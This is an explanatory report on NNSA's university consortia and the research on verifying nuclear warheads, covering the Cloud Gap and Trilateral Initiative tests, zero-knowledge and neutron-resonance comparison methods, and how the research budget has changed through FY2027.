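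Applications closed in February 2024. In March, a senior official from NNSA's proliferation-detection office was due to present the agency's goals for MTV at the consortium's annual workshop (Consortium for Monitoring, Technology, and Verification, *2024 MTV Workshop Final Agenda*, 2024). In June, NNSA (2024) gave the two awards to groups led by Georgia Tech and Tennessee. Michigan is in neither group, and it is unclear from the announcement whether it had applied.

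The Consortium for Monitoring, Technology, and Verification (MTV) was still active in 2025. Its website lists a summer school that year and participation in the University Program Review. MTV was probably working under an extension, as CVT had.

MTV appears to have ended without a successor devoted to verification. By 2026, PNNL's *National Nuclear Security Administration University Consortia* no longer listed it as active. That page covers only consortia that include PNNL, but PNNL had been a member of MTV. The page lists all four consortia that DNN R&D now supports, led by Berkeley, Georgia Tech, Florida and Tennessee, and none of them has arms-control verification as a main research area.

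Some of MTV's work probably continues in the Georgia Tech and Tennessee groups. Both universities belonged to MTV, and both groups work on radiation detection or related methods. The University of Hawaii, which led MTV's explosion monitoring, has joined the Tennessee group. That matters because the National Academies committee had already heard concerns about a shortage of future experts in that field. The committee also described MTV's seismology work as limited compared with earlier programs.

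CVT supported research at Princeton on confirming warheads, but Princeton belongs to none of the four current consortia. In 2025 a Princeton doctoral student, Jihye Jeon, won a prize at the University Program Review for collaborating with the national laboratories. According to PNNL, Jeon's subject was "Authenticatable Fissile Material Measurements," meaning measurements of plutonium or uranium that inspectors can trust. Jeon had mentors at two national laboratories, so the work met NNSA's aims for the consortia unusually well. Continuing it at Princeton will probably require money from outside the consortia.

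### What did $50 million buy at Berkeley?

The Berkeley consortium has published the most detailed results. Its first two awards provided $50 million over ten years, and Vujic and Goldblum counted what it had produced by February 2021. The last column below divides the full $50 million by each count.

| Result | Number | $50 million divided by the number |
|---|---|---|
| People supported | 551 | $91,000 |
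| Degrees of all kinds | 311 | $161,000 |
| Doctorates | 114 | $439,000 |
| Peer-reviewed papers | 364 | $137,000 |
| Alumni who had ever worked at a national laboratory or elsewhere in government | 131 | $382,000 |

The cost of about $440,000 per doctorate sounds high because it is the cost of the entire program divided by 114 people. The same money helped pay for 81 master's degrees, 116 bachelor's degrees, ten university courses and many of the 40 summer schools that the consortium supported. Other doctoral students were still working toward their degrees when the consortium did its count.

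The figure is too low for other reasons. DNN R&D says that the consortia supported their students "in part," so other grants or the universities must have paid some of the cost. The figure also leaves out the cost of the laboratory mentors' time. And some of the 114 would have found another way to pay for a doctorate in the same subject. The cost per additional nuclear scientist could be well above $440,000, but nobody can calculate it without knowing what the students would have done otherwise.

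The cost of supporting a student for a year is easier to estimate. *UT leads $25m nuclear technology consortium* (Oxford, 2024) reports that the Tennessee consortium planned to fund 35 graduate and 26 undergraduate researchers each year. Its budget of $5 million a year works out to about $82,000 per student, including whatever the award pays for professors, travel and equipment. This average still gives an undergraduate helping in a laboratory the same weight as a doctoral student working full time.

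Vujic and Goldblum also report that about 43% of the Berkeley consortium's alumni were working at national laboratories or elsewhere in government. The percentage must refer to a group of at most about 305 of the 551 people supported, because only 131 alumni had ever held such a job and some of them had since left. The rest were presumably still studying, or were professors and others who had never been students in the program.

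A 43% share is respectable for a program meant to supply staff to the laboratories and the government, but the consortium's figures cannot show how much difference the laboratory stays made. Berkeley is close to two national laboratories and had sent graduates to them long before 2011, and the figures do not compare the consortium's students with others from the same departments.

### Are the consortia producing enough people?

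In September 2020 DNN R&D told the National Academies committee that all the consortia together had supported at least 250 undergraduates and more than 500 graduate students over ten years, and that these students had earned 440 degrees, including 169 doctorates. More than 250 of the students had taken jobs related to nuclear nonproliferation, over 115 of them at the national laboratories. Five months later NNSA put the totals at nearly 500 degrees and more than 140 laboratory placements.

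Berkeley produced 114 of the 169 doctorates, or about two-thirds. CVT and the North Carolina State group produced the other roughly 55, although NNSA had awarded them a combined $50 million, the same amount Berkeley received. By the method in the table, their doctorates cost about $900,000 each, twice as much as Berkeley's. Most of that difference is probably due to timing, because Berkeley started three years earlier and many of the doctoral students who joined the newer consortia would not have finished by 2020.

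The laboratory placements come to about 14 a year, spread over more than a dozen laboratories. Whether that is enough depends on how many people the laboratories need to hire for this work, and DNN R&D had not set a target. It told the committee that its figures were meant to help it assess the university program as a whole and find areas to improve, not to compare consortia or to provide "a threshold goal for achievement."

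The committee thought the consortia were useful and recommended that NNSA keep funding them. But it could not tell whether they had produced more graduates than the earlier system of separate grants, or whether they were meeting the need. It suggested copying the National Science Foundation, which funds many university research centers and compares each center's results with those of earlier centers. DNN R&D had nearly ten years of its own data for such comparisons. The National Academies repeated the criticism in 2023.

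Comparing the consortia with one another would show which was doing better, but not whether the people they recruit would have joined the laboratories anyway. To find out, NNSA could track students who narrowly missed getting one of its fellowships. If they joined the laboratories almost as often as the winners, the fellowships would be having little effect on recruitment. The laboratories could also estimate how many specialists in each field they will need as their staff retire.

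Even an accurate count of laboratory hires would miss some of the program's effects, because it would leave out alumni who become government officials. The Consortium for Monitoring, Technology, and Verification, for example, has publicized the nomination of its alumnus Ethan Klein as U.S. chief technology officer. Officials with this training are useful to a government that may one day negotiate over nuclear or other technologies.

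### What happens to the research?

In its 2025 call, NNSA describes basic research as the consortia's main purpose and the training of specialists as a secondary benefit. The spending at Michigan suggests the opposite order, since Pozzi said when MTV began that most of its money would go to student fellowships, internships and travel. Doctoral students do much of the research at any university, so the same money can support both research and training, but a project that suits a student's thesis may not be the one inspectors need most.

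In NNSA's plan, universities prove the basic idea and the national laboratories develop it for practical use. DNN R&D told the committee that it did not specifically track whether this happened. The committee therefore could not judge the value of the research, and it recommended that NNSA record which university projects the laboratories or companies take up. The count of 364 papers from Berkeley shows that the students and professors were productive, but not whether any laboratory built an instrument from their work.

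## What has research on verifying warheads achieved without a treaty to use it?

Researchers can now tell a genuine object from a fake in the laboratory without revealing its design, but they have worked mostly with metal blocks and thin pieces of uranium. None of their methods is ready for inspectors to use on a warhead. The measurements that best identify a warhead also reveal the most about its design. Work on the problem goes back to 1967, when American inspectors examined real weapons alongside fakes. Even with X-rays, they missed more than a third of the fakes, and they saw a great deal of classified information.

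### The 1967 field test

In the early 1960s the United States proposed that both superpowers move weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses. The Soviet Union objected that this was not disarmament, so in September 1965 the American ambassador to the United Nations offered to obtain the uranium by destroying weapons under inspection. The United States would give up 60,000 kilograms if the Soviet Union gave up 40,000.

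The government used Project Cloud Gap to find out whether inspectors could confirm such destruction. The Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had set up the program in 1963 to test possible arms-control measures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*. The program's last test, FT-34, ran from June to October 1967 at four weapons plants, including Pantex.

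The organizers mixed 40 real weapons due for retirement with 32 fakes, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). Nearly all the inspectors were serving military officers with some background in nuclear weapons or chemistry. They worked in teams of two or four, and had to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason for calling it fake. Each team had one of four levels of access, each adding to the one before.

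| Level | What inspectors could do | Real weapons identified | Fakes identified | Classified items exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examine and weigh the outside | 85% | 3% | 34 |
| 2 | Look through access doors and use a Geiger counter | 90% | 40% | 41 |
| 3 | Use neutron and gamma-ray detectors | 92% | 53% | 60 |
| 4 | Study X-ray plates | 95% | 62% | 112 |

Teams at the lowest level gave the right answer about 48% of the time. They would have done better by calling every weapon real, which would have been right 56% of the time. The X-ray plates nearly doubled the number of classified items exposed but raised the share of fakes identified by only nine percentage points.

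These figures overstate what a careful host would give away. The organizers wanted to know how much inspectors could learn, so they hid nothing. For example, inspectors could work out the frequency of one weapon's radar fuze by measuring an antenna on its surface, which a host could have covered. The agency thought a purpose-built plant could protect most secrets if inspectors saw only the outside of the weapons. But it concluded that inspectors would need complete access to the destruction process to be reasonably certain the weapons were real.

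Inspectors did even worse at checking the uranium and plutonium that came out of the weapons. Laboratory staff tampered with 187 steps in the analysis, for instance by switching samples, and the inspectors caught seven. They caught most of those seven because equipment failed or the staff made a mistake. A team of three professional laboratory scientists caught none. The agency recommended that inspectors do such analysis only in a laboratory they fully control.

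Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, had expected little from the test and were no more impressed afterwards. The Commission's *Project Cloud Gap Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1967) attributes this to the government's earlier decision that fakes would not matter as long as each side handed over the agreed amount of uranium and plutonium.

That was a fair point about the 1965 proposal, which was meant to reduce stocks of material. Under a limit on warheads, though, a state could destroy dummies and keep its weapons. The commission's staff could think of no way to be sure a weapon was real except to explode it, which they did not recommend.

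### What the Trilateral Initiative could confirm

The next major attempt avoided the hardest part of the problem, which was confirming that an item was a warhead or a specific warhead component. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the Trilateral Initiative, a plan for the IAEA to monitor plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons. Some of this material was still in secret shapes. The three parties considered checking whether each item was a warhead or component but decided against it, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* by Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project. They settled for confirming that an item contained enough weapons-grade plutonium to matter.

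This approach is called attribute measurement. The parties agree on a few general properties, and an instrument checks whether the item has them. The initiative used three:

- The item contains plutonium.
- It has at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, which is true of American and Russian weapons but not of ordinary reactor plutonium.
- The mass of plutonium is above an agreed minimum.

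A gamma-ray detector can check the first two, because each isotope emits gamma rays at its own energies. A second detector estimates the mass by counting neutrons that arrive in groups, which come mainly from plutonium-240 atoms splitting on their own. If the neutrons indicated 120 grams of plutonium-240, and the gamma rays showed that this isotope made up 6% of the plutonium, the total plutonium mass would be 0.12 kg / 0.06 = 2 kg.

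The exact mass and isotope ratio were secret, so the instrument had to compare them with the agreed limits internally and display only "pass" or "fail." The hardware and software that do this are called an information barrier.

Attribute measurement cannot show that an item is a warhead, since any suitable lump of plutonium would pass. A template comparison can come closer by using an instrument to check whether items match a warhead or component that inspectors have already accepted as genuine. But the instrument has to take more detailed measurements, and everyone has to trust the reference item. The parties thought both requirements would raise much greater security problems than attribute measurement did.

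The initiative ended for political reasons. By November 2001 the United States and Russia had almost settled on a model verification agreement. But a separate deal on plutonium disposal in 2000 had already drawn attention away from the project, and the new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested in it. In 2002 the parties declared the work a success and closed the initiative. Neither country later signed an agreement with the IAEA.

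The initiative's joint working group found "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from doing the monitoring. Shea had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the American and Russian members of the group accepted it too. It was still somewhat optimistic, because the group thought practical monitoring would require both countries to build new processing plants to agreed designs, and nobody had begun negotiating those. Scientists did not demonstrate a prototype of the measuring system until 2009, seven years after the initiative closed. The legal work may have lasted better than the equipment. Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the model agreement could still serve as the basis for real ones.

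### How a zero-knowledge measurement works

Information barriers, which record secret data and then hide it, are hard to trust. A chip can have millions of parts about 50 nanometers across, too small for X-ray imaging to show whether someone has added a hidden function. In 2012, Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* proposed an alternative meant to avoid recording the secret data at all.

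The idea of verifying warheads with a zero-knowledge proof came from a lunch conversation, according to the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's *Physicists developing novel technique that could facilitate nuclear disarmament* (2014). Alexander Glaser, a Princeton physicist, said he wanted to verify a warhead without learning anything about it. David Dobkin, a computer scientist, told him this was called a zero-knowledge proof. In such a proof, one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

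The three researchers worked out the physics in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). Their method is a template comparison that uses bubble detectors, which are glass tubes of gel full of tiny liquid droplets on the verge of boiling. When a fast neutron strikes a droplet, it becomes a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in place, so a detector adds up successive exposures without any electronics. An inspection would go as follows:

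1. The two sides agree on a reference warhead, which the inspector might choose from a deployed missile. They also agree on the total number of bubbles that each detector should have at the end.
2. In private, the host measures how many bubbles appear at each detector position when neutrons pass through a genuine warhead. The host then exposes new detectors to enough neutrons to make up the difference between that number and the agreed total. Inspectors never see these preloads.
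3. The host presents the reference warhead, the item to be checked and a preloaded set of detectors for each. The inspector chooses at random which set to use with which object.
4. Both sides monitor the neutron source while it irradiates the objects, to make sure that it delivers the agreed exposure.
5. Both sides count the bubbles. If the objects match, every detector has about the agreed total, which is also what it would show if there had been no object in the beam.

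Suppose the agreed total for one detector is 5,000 bubbles, the number Glaser (2015) used in simulations, and a genuine warhead adds 3,500. The host therefore preloads 1,500. Random counts like these typically vary by the square root of the expected number, so the total should usually fall within about 71 (√5,000) of 5,000. A substitute that blocks fewer neutrons might add 4,000, bringing the total to 5,500.

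| Object and preload | Preload | Object adds | Total | Difference from 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine item, honest preload | 1,500 | 3,500 | 5,000 | None |
| Substitute, honest preload | 1,500 | 4,000 | 5,500 | 7 spreads too high |
| Substitute, preload made to match it | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | None |
| Genuine item, preload made for the substitute | 1,000 | 3,500 | 4,500 | 7 spreads too low |

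With an honest preload, the substitute stands out by about seven standard deviations, which would almost never happen by chance. The genuine item shows only the total everyone agreed on in advance.

The third row shows how a host could try to cheat. The inspector guards against this by choosing at random which set of detectors to use with each object. With two objects and two sets of detectors, there is an even chance that the inspector's pairing will be the opposite of the one the host needs, which would make both totals wrong. A cheating host would have only a (1/2)⁵ chance, or about 3%, of getting through five rounds.

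The random variation must not reveal anything either. If the host preloaded exactly 1,500 bubbles every time, all the variation would come from the 3,500 that the warhead adds, and the spread would be √3,500, or about 59. After enough repeat measurements, an inspector could work back from 59 to 3,500. The host prevents this by preloading with real neutrons, which add their own random variation and raise the spread to about 71.

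### The first experiments

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues from Princeton and Yale tried the method on two-inch cubes of steel and aluminum in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). They arranged the cubes under a cover, placed seven detectors behind them, and set the agreed total at 1,191 bubbles.

When the inspected arrangement matched the reference, the totals varied no more than chance would explain. The researchers easily detected a fake with the cubes swapped from left to right, and others with one steel cube added or removed. A fake with an aluminum cube in place of a steel one was harder to detect. A genuine item would produce a result at least that far off about 1.3% of the time, so they suggested a stricter test or repeated measurements.

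Longer exposures would make such subtle changes easier to detect, because the random spread falls from about 2.9% of the total at 1,191 bubbles to 1.4% at 5,000. The experiment used only one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it demonstrated the principle but provided little evidence about real warheads.

Researchers at MIT have concentrated on a different kind of fake, one with the right metal but the wrong isotopes. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian's *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes a test that uses gamma rays to detect such fakes. Each isotope absorbs gamma rays at certain energies and re-emits them, so the strength of the returning signal depends on which isotopes are present. The researchers found they could distinguish stand-ins for genuine warheads from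 stand-ins for fake ones with high confidence in a realistic amount of time.

They then turned to slow neutrons, which each isotope absorbs strongly at its own set of energies, called resonances. Hecla and Danagoulian simulated the method in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (2018), and Engel and Danagoulian tested it experimentally in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019).

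To protect the design, the host adds a filter of secret composition to the beam, so the inspector measures only the item and the filter together. If the result indicated 6 kilograms of plutonium, the inspector would learn only that the item contained no more than 6. Engel and Danagoulian calculate that filters with one or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium would make this upper limit too loose to be useful. The host leaves the same filter in place for the reference item and the inspected item, so a difference between the two items still shows up. MIT calls the method physical cryptography because the filter disguises the data before any instrument records it.

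### Can inspectors trust the reference warhead?

Both the Princeton and MIT methods show only that objects match. In September 2014, less than three months after the *Nature* paper appeared, eight experts from Sandia and one from Los Alamos met to look for flaws in it. They pointed out that a host could pass every test with identical empty containers (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, 2015). So the inspector must already trust that at least one of the objects is a real warhead.

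The usual way to guard against a fake reference warhead is to take the reference from a missile on active duty. A state that put dummies on its missiles would weaken its deterrent, and it could not know which missile the inspector would choose. The panel also suggested comparing warheads from several randomly chosen missiles, since the host could then cheat only by putting matching fakes on many of them.

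But inspectors would also have to keep the reference under guard or seal for as long as they needed it, perhaps for the life of the treaty. The panel left open whether a similar method could compare a warhead with the reference as it was years earlier. Better record-keeping could help with part of this. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a way for states to exchange protected data and track warheads, intended for use alongside physical inspections.

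### What happens when a test goes wrong?

A zero-knowledge measurement protects the design only when the objects match and the equipment works properly. If the neutron source in the earlier example stopped halfway, the genuine warhead would add 1,750 bubbles instead of 3,500, for a total of 3,250. An inspector who knew the exposure was half the agreed amount could double the missing 1,750 and learn how many neutrons the warhead normally lets through. A slight misalignment would also leak information, because the edges of components would show up as extra bubbles on one side and missing bubbles on the other.

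The panel saw a related problem with proving the equipment works. Inspectors would want to see it reject a known fake, but that result would expose part of the preload. The panel proposed pooling all the detectors before counting, so that inspectors could see that something was wrong but not where. The panel was not sure that even this would protect everything.

Repeating the test is also slow. A computer can run a zero-knowledge proof thousands of times, whereas each measurement of a warhead could take tens of minutes to hours. The panel doubted that inspectors could make many more than a few dozen measurements per object. Testing more objects at once makes each round more informative. Philippe and colleagues calculate that in an inspection of ten items, a cheating host would get through a single round at most 19% of the time if a mismatched pair had a 10% chance of passing.

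The panel nevertheless thought the inspector's last-minute choice was a valuable idea that other methods could borrow, because it reduces how much inspectors have to trust the equipment.

### Can both sides trust the equipment?

The panel's leader, Peter Marleau, later developed an alternative that lets the inspecting side control the detector throughout, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements*. He worked on it with a postdoctoral researcher from Michigan and a graduate student from Berkeley.

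The method compares two objects through a patterned mask. Whenever the mask lets neutrons through from part of one object, it blocks them from the same part of the other. If the objects are identical, the combined count stays level. The host does not have to preload the detector, so it holds no secret for the inspector to find. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues tested the method with matching and non-matching objects in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (2025). They concluded that it would raise the alarm often enough to encourage a host to comply.

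Others have tried to make the equipment easier to check. Philippe and d'Errico built a sensor whose material itself makes the data trustworthy, so nobody has to rely on secure electronics (*A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, 2020). Kowitt, Moore and colleagues at MIT and PNNL replaced the digital electronics with about 500 ordinary components, such as transistors and resistors (*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, 2026). All are large enough to X-ray or take apart, and only 15 ever carry the raw signal that might contain secrets.

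The system sends pulses of neutrons through an object to a detector two meters away. Slow neutrons arrive later than fast ones, so arrival time indicates energy. Its circuit counts neutrons in only two short periods after each pulse. In one period, the neutrons have an energy at which uranium-235 absorbs them strongly, and in the other they do not. The ratio of the two count rates falls as the amount of uranium-235 in the beam rises.

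Highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a genuine component, gave a ratio of 0.372 ± 0.008. Depleted uranium, the fake, gave 0.482 ± 0.016. The gap between them, measured in standard deviations, is

(0.482 − 0.372) / √(0.008² + 0.016²) ≈ 6

so chance is an extremely unlikely explanation. This result leaves out one of the three days of measurements, when the neutron source was unstable. After a correction for that day, the same formula gives a gap of about 3.6, which is still clear but leaves much less margin.

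The group did not solve the whole trust problem. Someone could still tamper with the detector, the power supply, the cables or the neutron source. One proposal is for the inspecting side to supply several copies of the equipment, from which the host takes apart all but two. With n copies, the chance that two altered ones both survive is

p = 2 / [n(n − 1)]

or about 2% for ten copies. But an inspector who wanted to spy might need to alter only one, and a single altered copy out of ten would survive 20% of the time. The host would therefore need many more copies, or some other way of checking the two that remain.

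### Who paid for these experiments?

NNSA paid for much of this work, but not the earliest steps. According to the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, the zero-knowledge project started with a seed grant from the Simons Foundation of Vancouver, made through the nonprofit Global Zero. The State Department and the Department of Energy also contributed. NNSA then provided $3.5 million over five years.

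That money was probably Princeton's share of the award for CVT, the Michigan-led university consortium. NNSA had announced the award three months earlier, and it also ran for five years. The Simons Foundation Canada's *Princeton and PPPL Share in $25 Million Nuclear Disarmament Research Project* links that money to the award. The Department of Energy's catalogue lists NNSA as the sponsor of the 2014 paper, under a contract with the University of Michigan. Princeton University (2016) also says NNSA funded the cube experiment through CVT.

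Similarly, Sandia paid for its earlier research from its own discretionary budget, and DNN R&D then funded five years of development of the mask technique. At MIT, an NNSA award paid for part of the 2026 experiment, and a university fellowship supported its lead author.

In both the Princeton and Sandia cases, someone outside NNSA's normal selection process decided to put a small amount of money into an untested idea, and NNSA was willing to spend more once there was something to build on. Two successes cannot show how many other ideas received seed money and failed, or never received any.

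### How far are these methods from use?

The zero-knowledge and physical-cryptography methods are probably at about level 3 or 4 on the nine-level readiness scale. This estimate is based on the published experiments and is not an official rating. Researchers have confirmed the basic physics and built working laboratory systems, but they have not shown that the systems work on objects as large and complicated as a warhead, or inside a weapons plant.

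The clearest gap is in the test objects, because Kowitt and colleagues used uranium and depleted uranium no more than two millimeters thick and had no plutonium. They have not yet tested whether their system can detect a fake that has the right isotopes in the wrong shape. They also warn that small differences in how inspectors position a genuine warhead could make it fail.

Researchers have started to close this gap with more realistic materials. *Isotopic Measurements of SNM using a Portable Neutron Resonance Transmission System* (Zalavadia et al., 2026) reports measurements of highly enriched uranium, depleted uranium and reactor-grade plutonium. Two hours of data were enough to show each material's resonances, and the results were within 5% of the known enrichment for uranium and 6% of the known isotopic composition for plutonium. Portable equipment can therefore collect the necessary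 data, but the method records the full spectrum, so a host would need to combine it with a filter or an information barrier.

The national laboratories are also taking up ideas from the universities. *Zero-Knowledge Protocol Imaging for Future Arms Control Treaties* (Gilbert, Fiedler and colleagues, 2024) is a collaboration between PNNL, Livermore and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, aimed at treaties that might require inspectors to tell one type of warhead from another. Those laboratories are more likely than a university to eventually test a method on real components.

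The host country's weapons experts would want to spend a long time looking for ways this equipment could leak secrets before they let any of it near a warhead, and the inspecting country's experts would look just as hard for ways the host could cheat. The IAEA's enrichment monitor took nearly ten years to get from a statement of needs to installation, even though it had a permanent customer and its measurements were much less sensitive. Warhead confirmation would probably take at least as long.

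Negotiators who needed something sooner would have to rely on simpler checks. Attribute measurement is closer to use because a prototype has existed since 2009, but anyone reviving it would have to deal with old electronics, and it cannot confirm that an object is a warhead. For a treaty that limited only the number of warheads, the simplest option is the baseline neutron check in NPAC's 2020 plan.

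## What has kept the funding going between treaties?

The funding has continued mainly because intelligence agencies, the armed forces and counterterrorism programs can also use the research. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor, and two months later the administration asked Congress to increase funding for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation R&D by 1%. Work to prepare for future agreements gets much less money, and its budget has recently shrunk. The research funding is also insecure, because Congress approves it one year at a time. For both FY2026 and FY2027, House appropriators proposed cutting the account that pays for the research by more than a tenth.

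### Budgets since the late 1990s

The table lists NNSA's research budget alongside the main treaty events. The first row is the yearly average of a five-year total that GAO reported in 2002. The 2017 and 2020 figures are the National Academies' totals for NNSA monitoring research, which include about $30 million a year from NPAC. The later figures cover DNN R&D alone and come from Nikitin's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024) and the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The third column gives approximate amounts adjusted for consumer prices.

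| Fiscal year | Budget ($ million) | In 2024 prices | Treaty events |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1998–2002 (average) | 240 | 440 | Senate rejects the comprehensive test ban (1999) |
| 2017 | 438 | 560 | New START in force since 2011; Russia suspends a plutonium disposal agreement |
| 2020 | 543 | 660 | Treaty on medium-range missiles has just ended; New START inspections pause |
| 2023 | 768 | 790 | Russia suspends New START |
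| 2024 | 766 | 770 | Russia withdraws its ratification of the test ban |
| 2025 | 778 | 760 | None |
| 2026 | 809 | – | New START expires |
| 2027 (request) | 819 | – | No successor |

Adjusted for inflation, the budget was roughly 70% higher in 2025 than around 2000. It did not fall sharply after any of the treaty setbacks, and the largest increase came between 2020 and 2023, when American inspectors could not visit Russian bases.

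The loss of inspections probably did not cause that increase. About half of the growth between 2020 and 2026 went to the Nonproliferation Stewardship Program, NNSA's response to staff retirements that would have happened with or without a treaty.

The budget has not kept up with inflation since 2023. It rose 1% over the next two years, while consumer prices rose nearly 6%. The 4% increase for 2026 made up at most part of the difference.

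### What changed when New START expired

New START's expiry did little to reduce demand for NNSA's research. Inspections had already stopped during the pandemic, and most of the unsolved technical problems concern warheads in storage, which New START did not limit.

The president signed the FY2026 appropriation about two weeks before the treaty expired. The FY2027 request was the first after the expiry. It went to Congress on April 3, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). The request would raise both DNN R&D and NPAC's Monitoring and Verification line by about 1%. The Department of Energy describes the NPAC request as having "no significant changes."

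A program tied to a single agreement did much worse. The United States and Russia each promised to convert 34 metric tons of surplus weapons plutonium into a form that could not be used in weapons again. Russia suspended its participation in October 2016, as Nikitin recounts, but the United States carried on, planning to dilute its plutonium in South Carolina and bury it in New Mexico.

Funding for the construction project fell from $77.2 million in FY2024 to $10 million in FY2026. A presidential order halted most of the dilution program in May 2025. NNSA is now ending the construction project and plans to move the equipment to a plant that will make plutonium cores for new warheads.

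The plutonium-dilution project lost support partly because cooperation with Russia ended. It was also late and over budget, and the administration wanted some of the plutonium for reactor fuel. No intelligence agency or military command needed diluted plutonium, so the project had no other customer to defend it.

### Who else wants the research?

Having uses beyond treaty verification helps keep detection research funded. For example, the FY2027 request would give Nuclear Detonation Detection $9.4 million more, the largest dollar increase within DNN R&D outside the stewardship program. Part of that money would pay for research on finding small underground tests that a foreign government is trying to hide. The United States wants to know about such tests even though it has not ratified the comprehensive test ban. The satellite sensors in the same budget line serve what the Department of Energy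 calls "nuclear warfighting, space control, and nuclear test treaty monitoring missions."

Research with several possible uses can also survive a change of administration more easily, because officials can describe it differently. Nikitin reports that the Biden administration's FY2025 request sought money for a Space Monitoring and Verification Program to support the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit. Two years later, the Department of Energy still planned research on monitoring nuclear threats in space, but listed it under "independent nuclear monitoring capabilities" and did not mention the treaty. The two descriptions probably cover much of the same work.

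Budgets within the nonproliferation account fit this explanation too. Between FY2024 and FY2026 the whole account shrank by 8%, but DNN R&D grew by 6%. The program that removes weapons-usable material from civilian sites around the world lost a third of its funding. Its work reduces the risk of nuclear terrorism, but the armed forces cannot use it to track a rival's arsenal.

The department's wording is weaker evidence, because officials write budget justifications to persuade the current administration and Congress. When treaties are out of favor, officials have a reason to emphasize military uses, even though laboratory scientists may be doing much the same work as before.

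### Laboratories and universities

The national laboratories are permanent institutions, and some of the nonproliferation budget pays for obligations that outlast any project. The FY2027 request includes $14.1 million for the pensions of people who worked at Livermore and Los Alamos when the University of California ran them. That is almost as much as DNN R&D spends each year on three university consortia. The request would also fund a fourth group of trainees in a program for future technical leaders at the laboratories.

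But the laboratories' permanence does not protect verification research in particular. They also design warheads, and the administration has asked for $7.1 billion more for weapons work in FY2027, an increase nearly nine times DNN R&D's entire budget. If a laboratory lost its verification projects, it could move many of the physicists to the weapons program. Its managers therefore have more reason to defend the laboratory's total funding than verification's share of it. The stewardship program likewise keeps people with rare skills employed without committing them to treaty work.

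Members of Congress may also support the research because it brings grants to universities in their districts. Congress created the consortium program in 2009, and its recent decisions suggest that it still cares about university funding. The FY2026 weapons budget had a $100 million line for academic programs, but the administration requested nothing for it in FY2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would authorize more than the administration requested. House appropriators did not restore the line in their instructions, but they told NNSA that any reorganization must preserve "mission-relevant university research," according to the Congressional Research Service.

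This support is real, but it cannot explain most of DNN R&D's budget, because the consortia receive only about 2.5% of it. It also does not protect particular subjects. NNSA let the Michigan verification consortium end but kept funding the same number of consortia, so the universities as a group lost nothing.

### How large is the hedge?

The government also pays for verification research so that it will have usable methods if negotiations resume. NPAC's plans for FY2027 include monitoring methods for "potential arms control with Russia, China or others," for new kinds of weapons, and for regions whose governments have agreed to ban nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy also wants to keep experts and equipment ready for inspections at foreign weapons facilities.

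If this were the main reason for the funding, NPAC's budget should have grown as New START neared its end. Instead it fell from $230.7 million in FY2023 to $212 million in FY2026, before adjusting for inflation. NPAC's budget also covers export reviews and support for civil nuclear trade, but its Monitoring and Verification line fell too, by 13% in FY2026 alone.

The department does not plan to reverse that cut soon. Its projections for Monitoring and Verification, in millions of dollars, show the line still below its FY2025 level in FY2031:

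| FY2025 enacted | FY2026 enacted | FY2027 request | FY2028 projection | FY2031 projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118.1 | 102.8 | 104.0 | 108.6 | 115.2 |

If prices rose by 2% a year, $115.2 million in FY2031 would buy about as much as $102 million in FY2025, a real cut of 13% over six years. The hedge costs less than any of these figures, because the budget line also pays for other work, such as support for the IAEA.

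Progress on the hedge may be slow even when it is funded. In the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification*, NNSA planned to complete a major refurbishment of the warhead-monitoring facility at Pantex in FY2026. The FY2027 plans include the same task in almost identical words. The work has probably slipped by a year, although the FY2027 entry could be for a further phase.

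Research on confirming warheads needs funding before talks begin, because the methods are still in the laboratory and could take a decade or more to develop. A supporter of the current budget could answer that NPAC needs less money when no government is negotiating, and can expand once talks begin. That would work for training inspectors or buying more copies of an existing detector.

### Do the other customers change the research?

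Because the hedge is small, verification research depends heavily on work that DNN R&D funds for other reasons. The office's Proliferation Detection program aims to monitor foreign weapons development "irrespective of treaties or agreements." Its work on foreign warheads still covers most of the stages that a treaty limiting all warheads would need to monitor.

For some limits, it makes little difference whether the researchers had a treaty in mind. A seismic station outside Russia records an underground explosion in the same way whether the data go to a treaty office or an intelligence agency. During the 1970s, interest in Soviet weapons kept American seismology going and also improved test-ban monitoring. Independent methods like this keep working if the other side refuses inspections, as Russia did under New START, and they can also help inspectors choose which sites to visit.

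Warheads in storage are different because inspectors can check them only with the host's permission, and the host will want to examine the instruments first. An intelligence agency has no use for an information barrier and would prefer that the target not know about the sensor.

A manager who has to satisfy both kinds of customer thus has reason to favor sensors that work from far away and designs that stay secret. In 2020, DNN R&D preferred other topics to arms control, which is consistent with this incentive but could also be because the arms-control proposals were worse.

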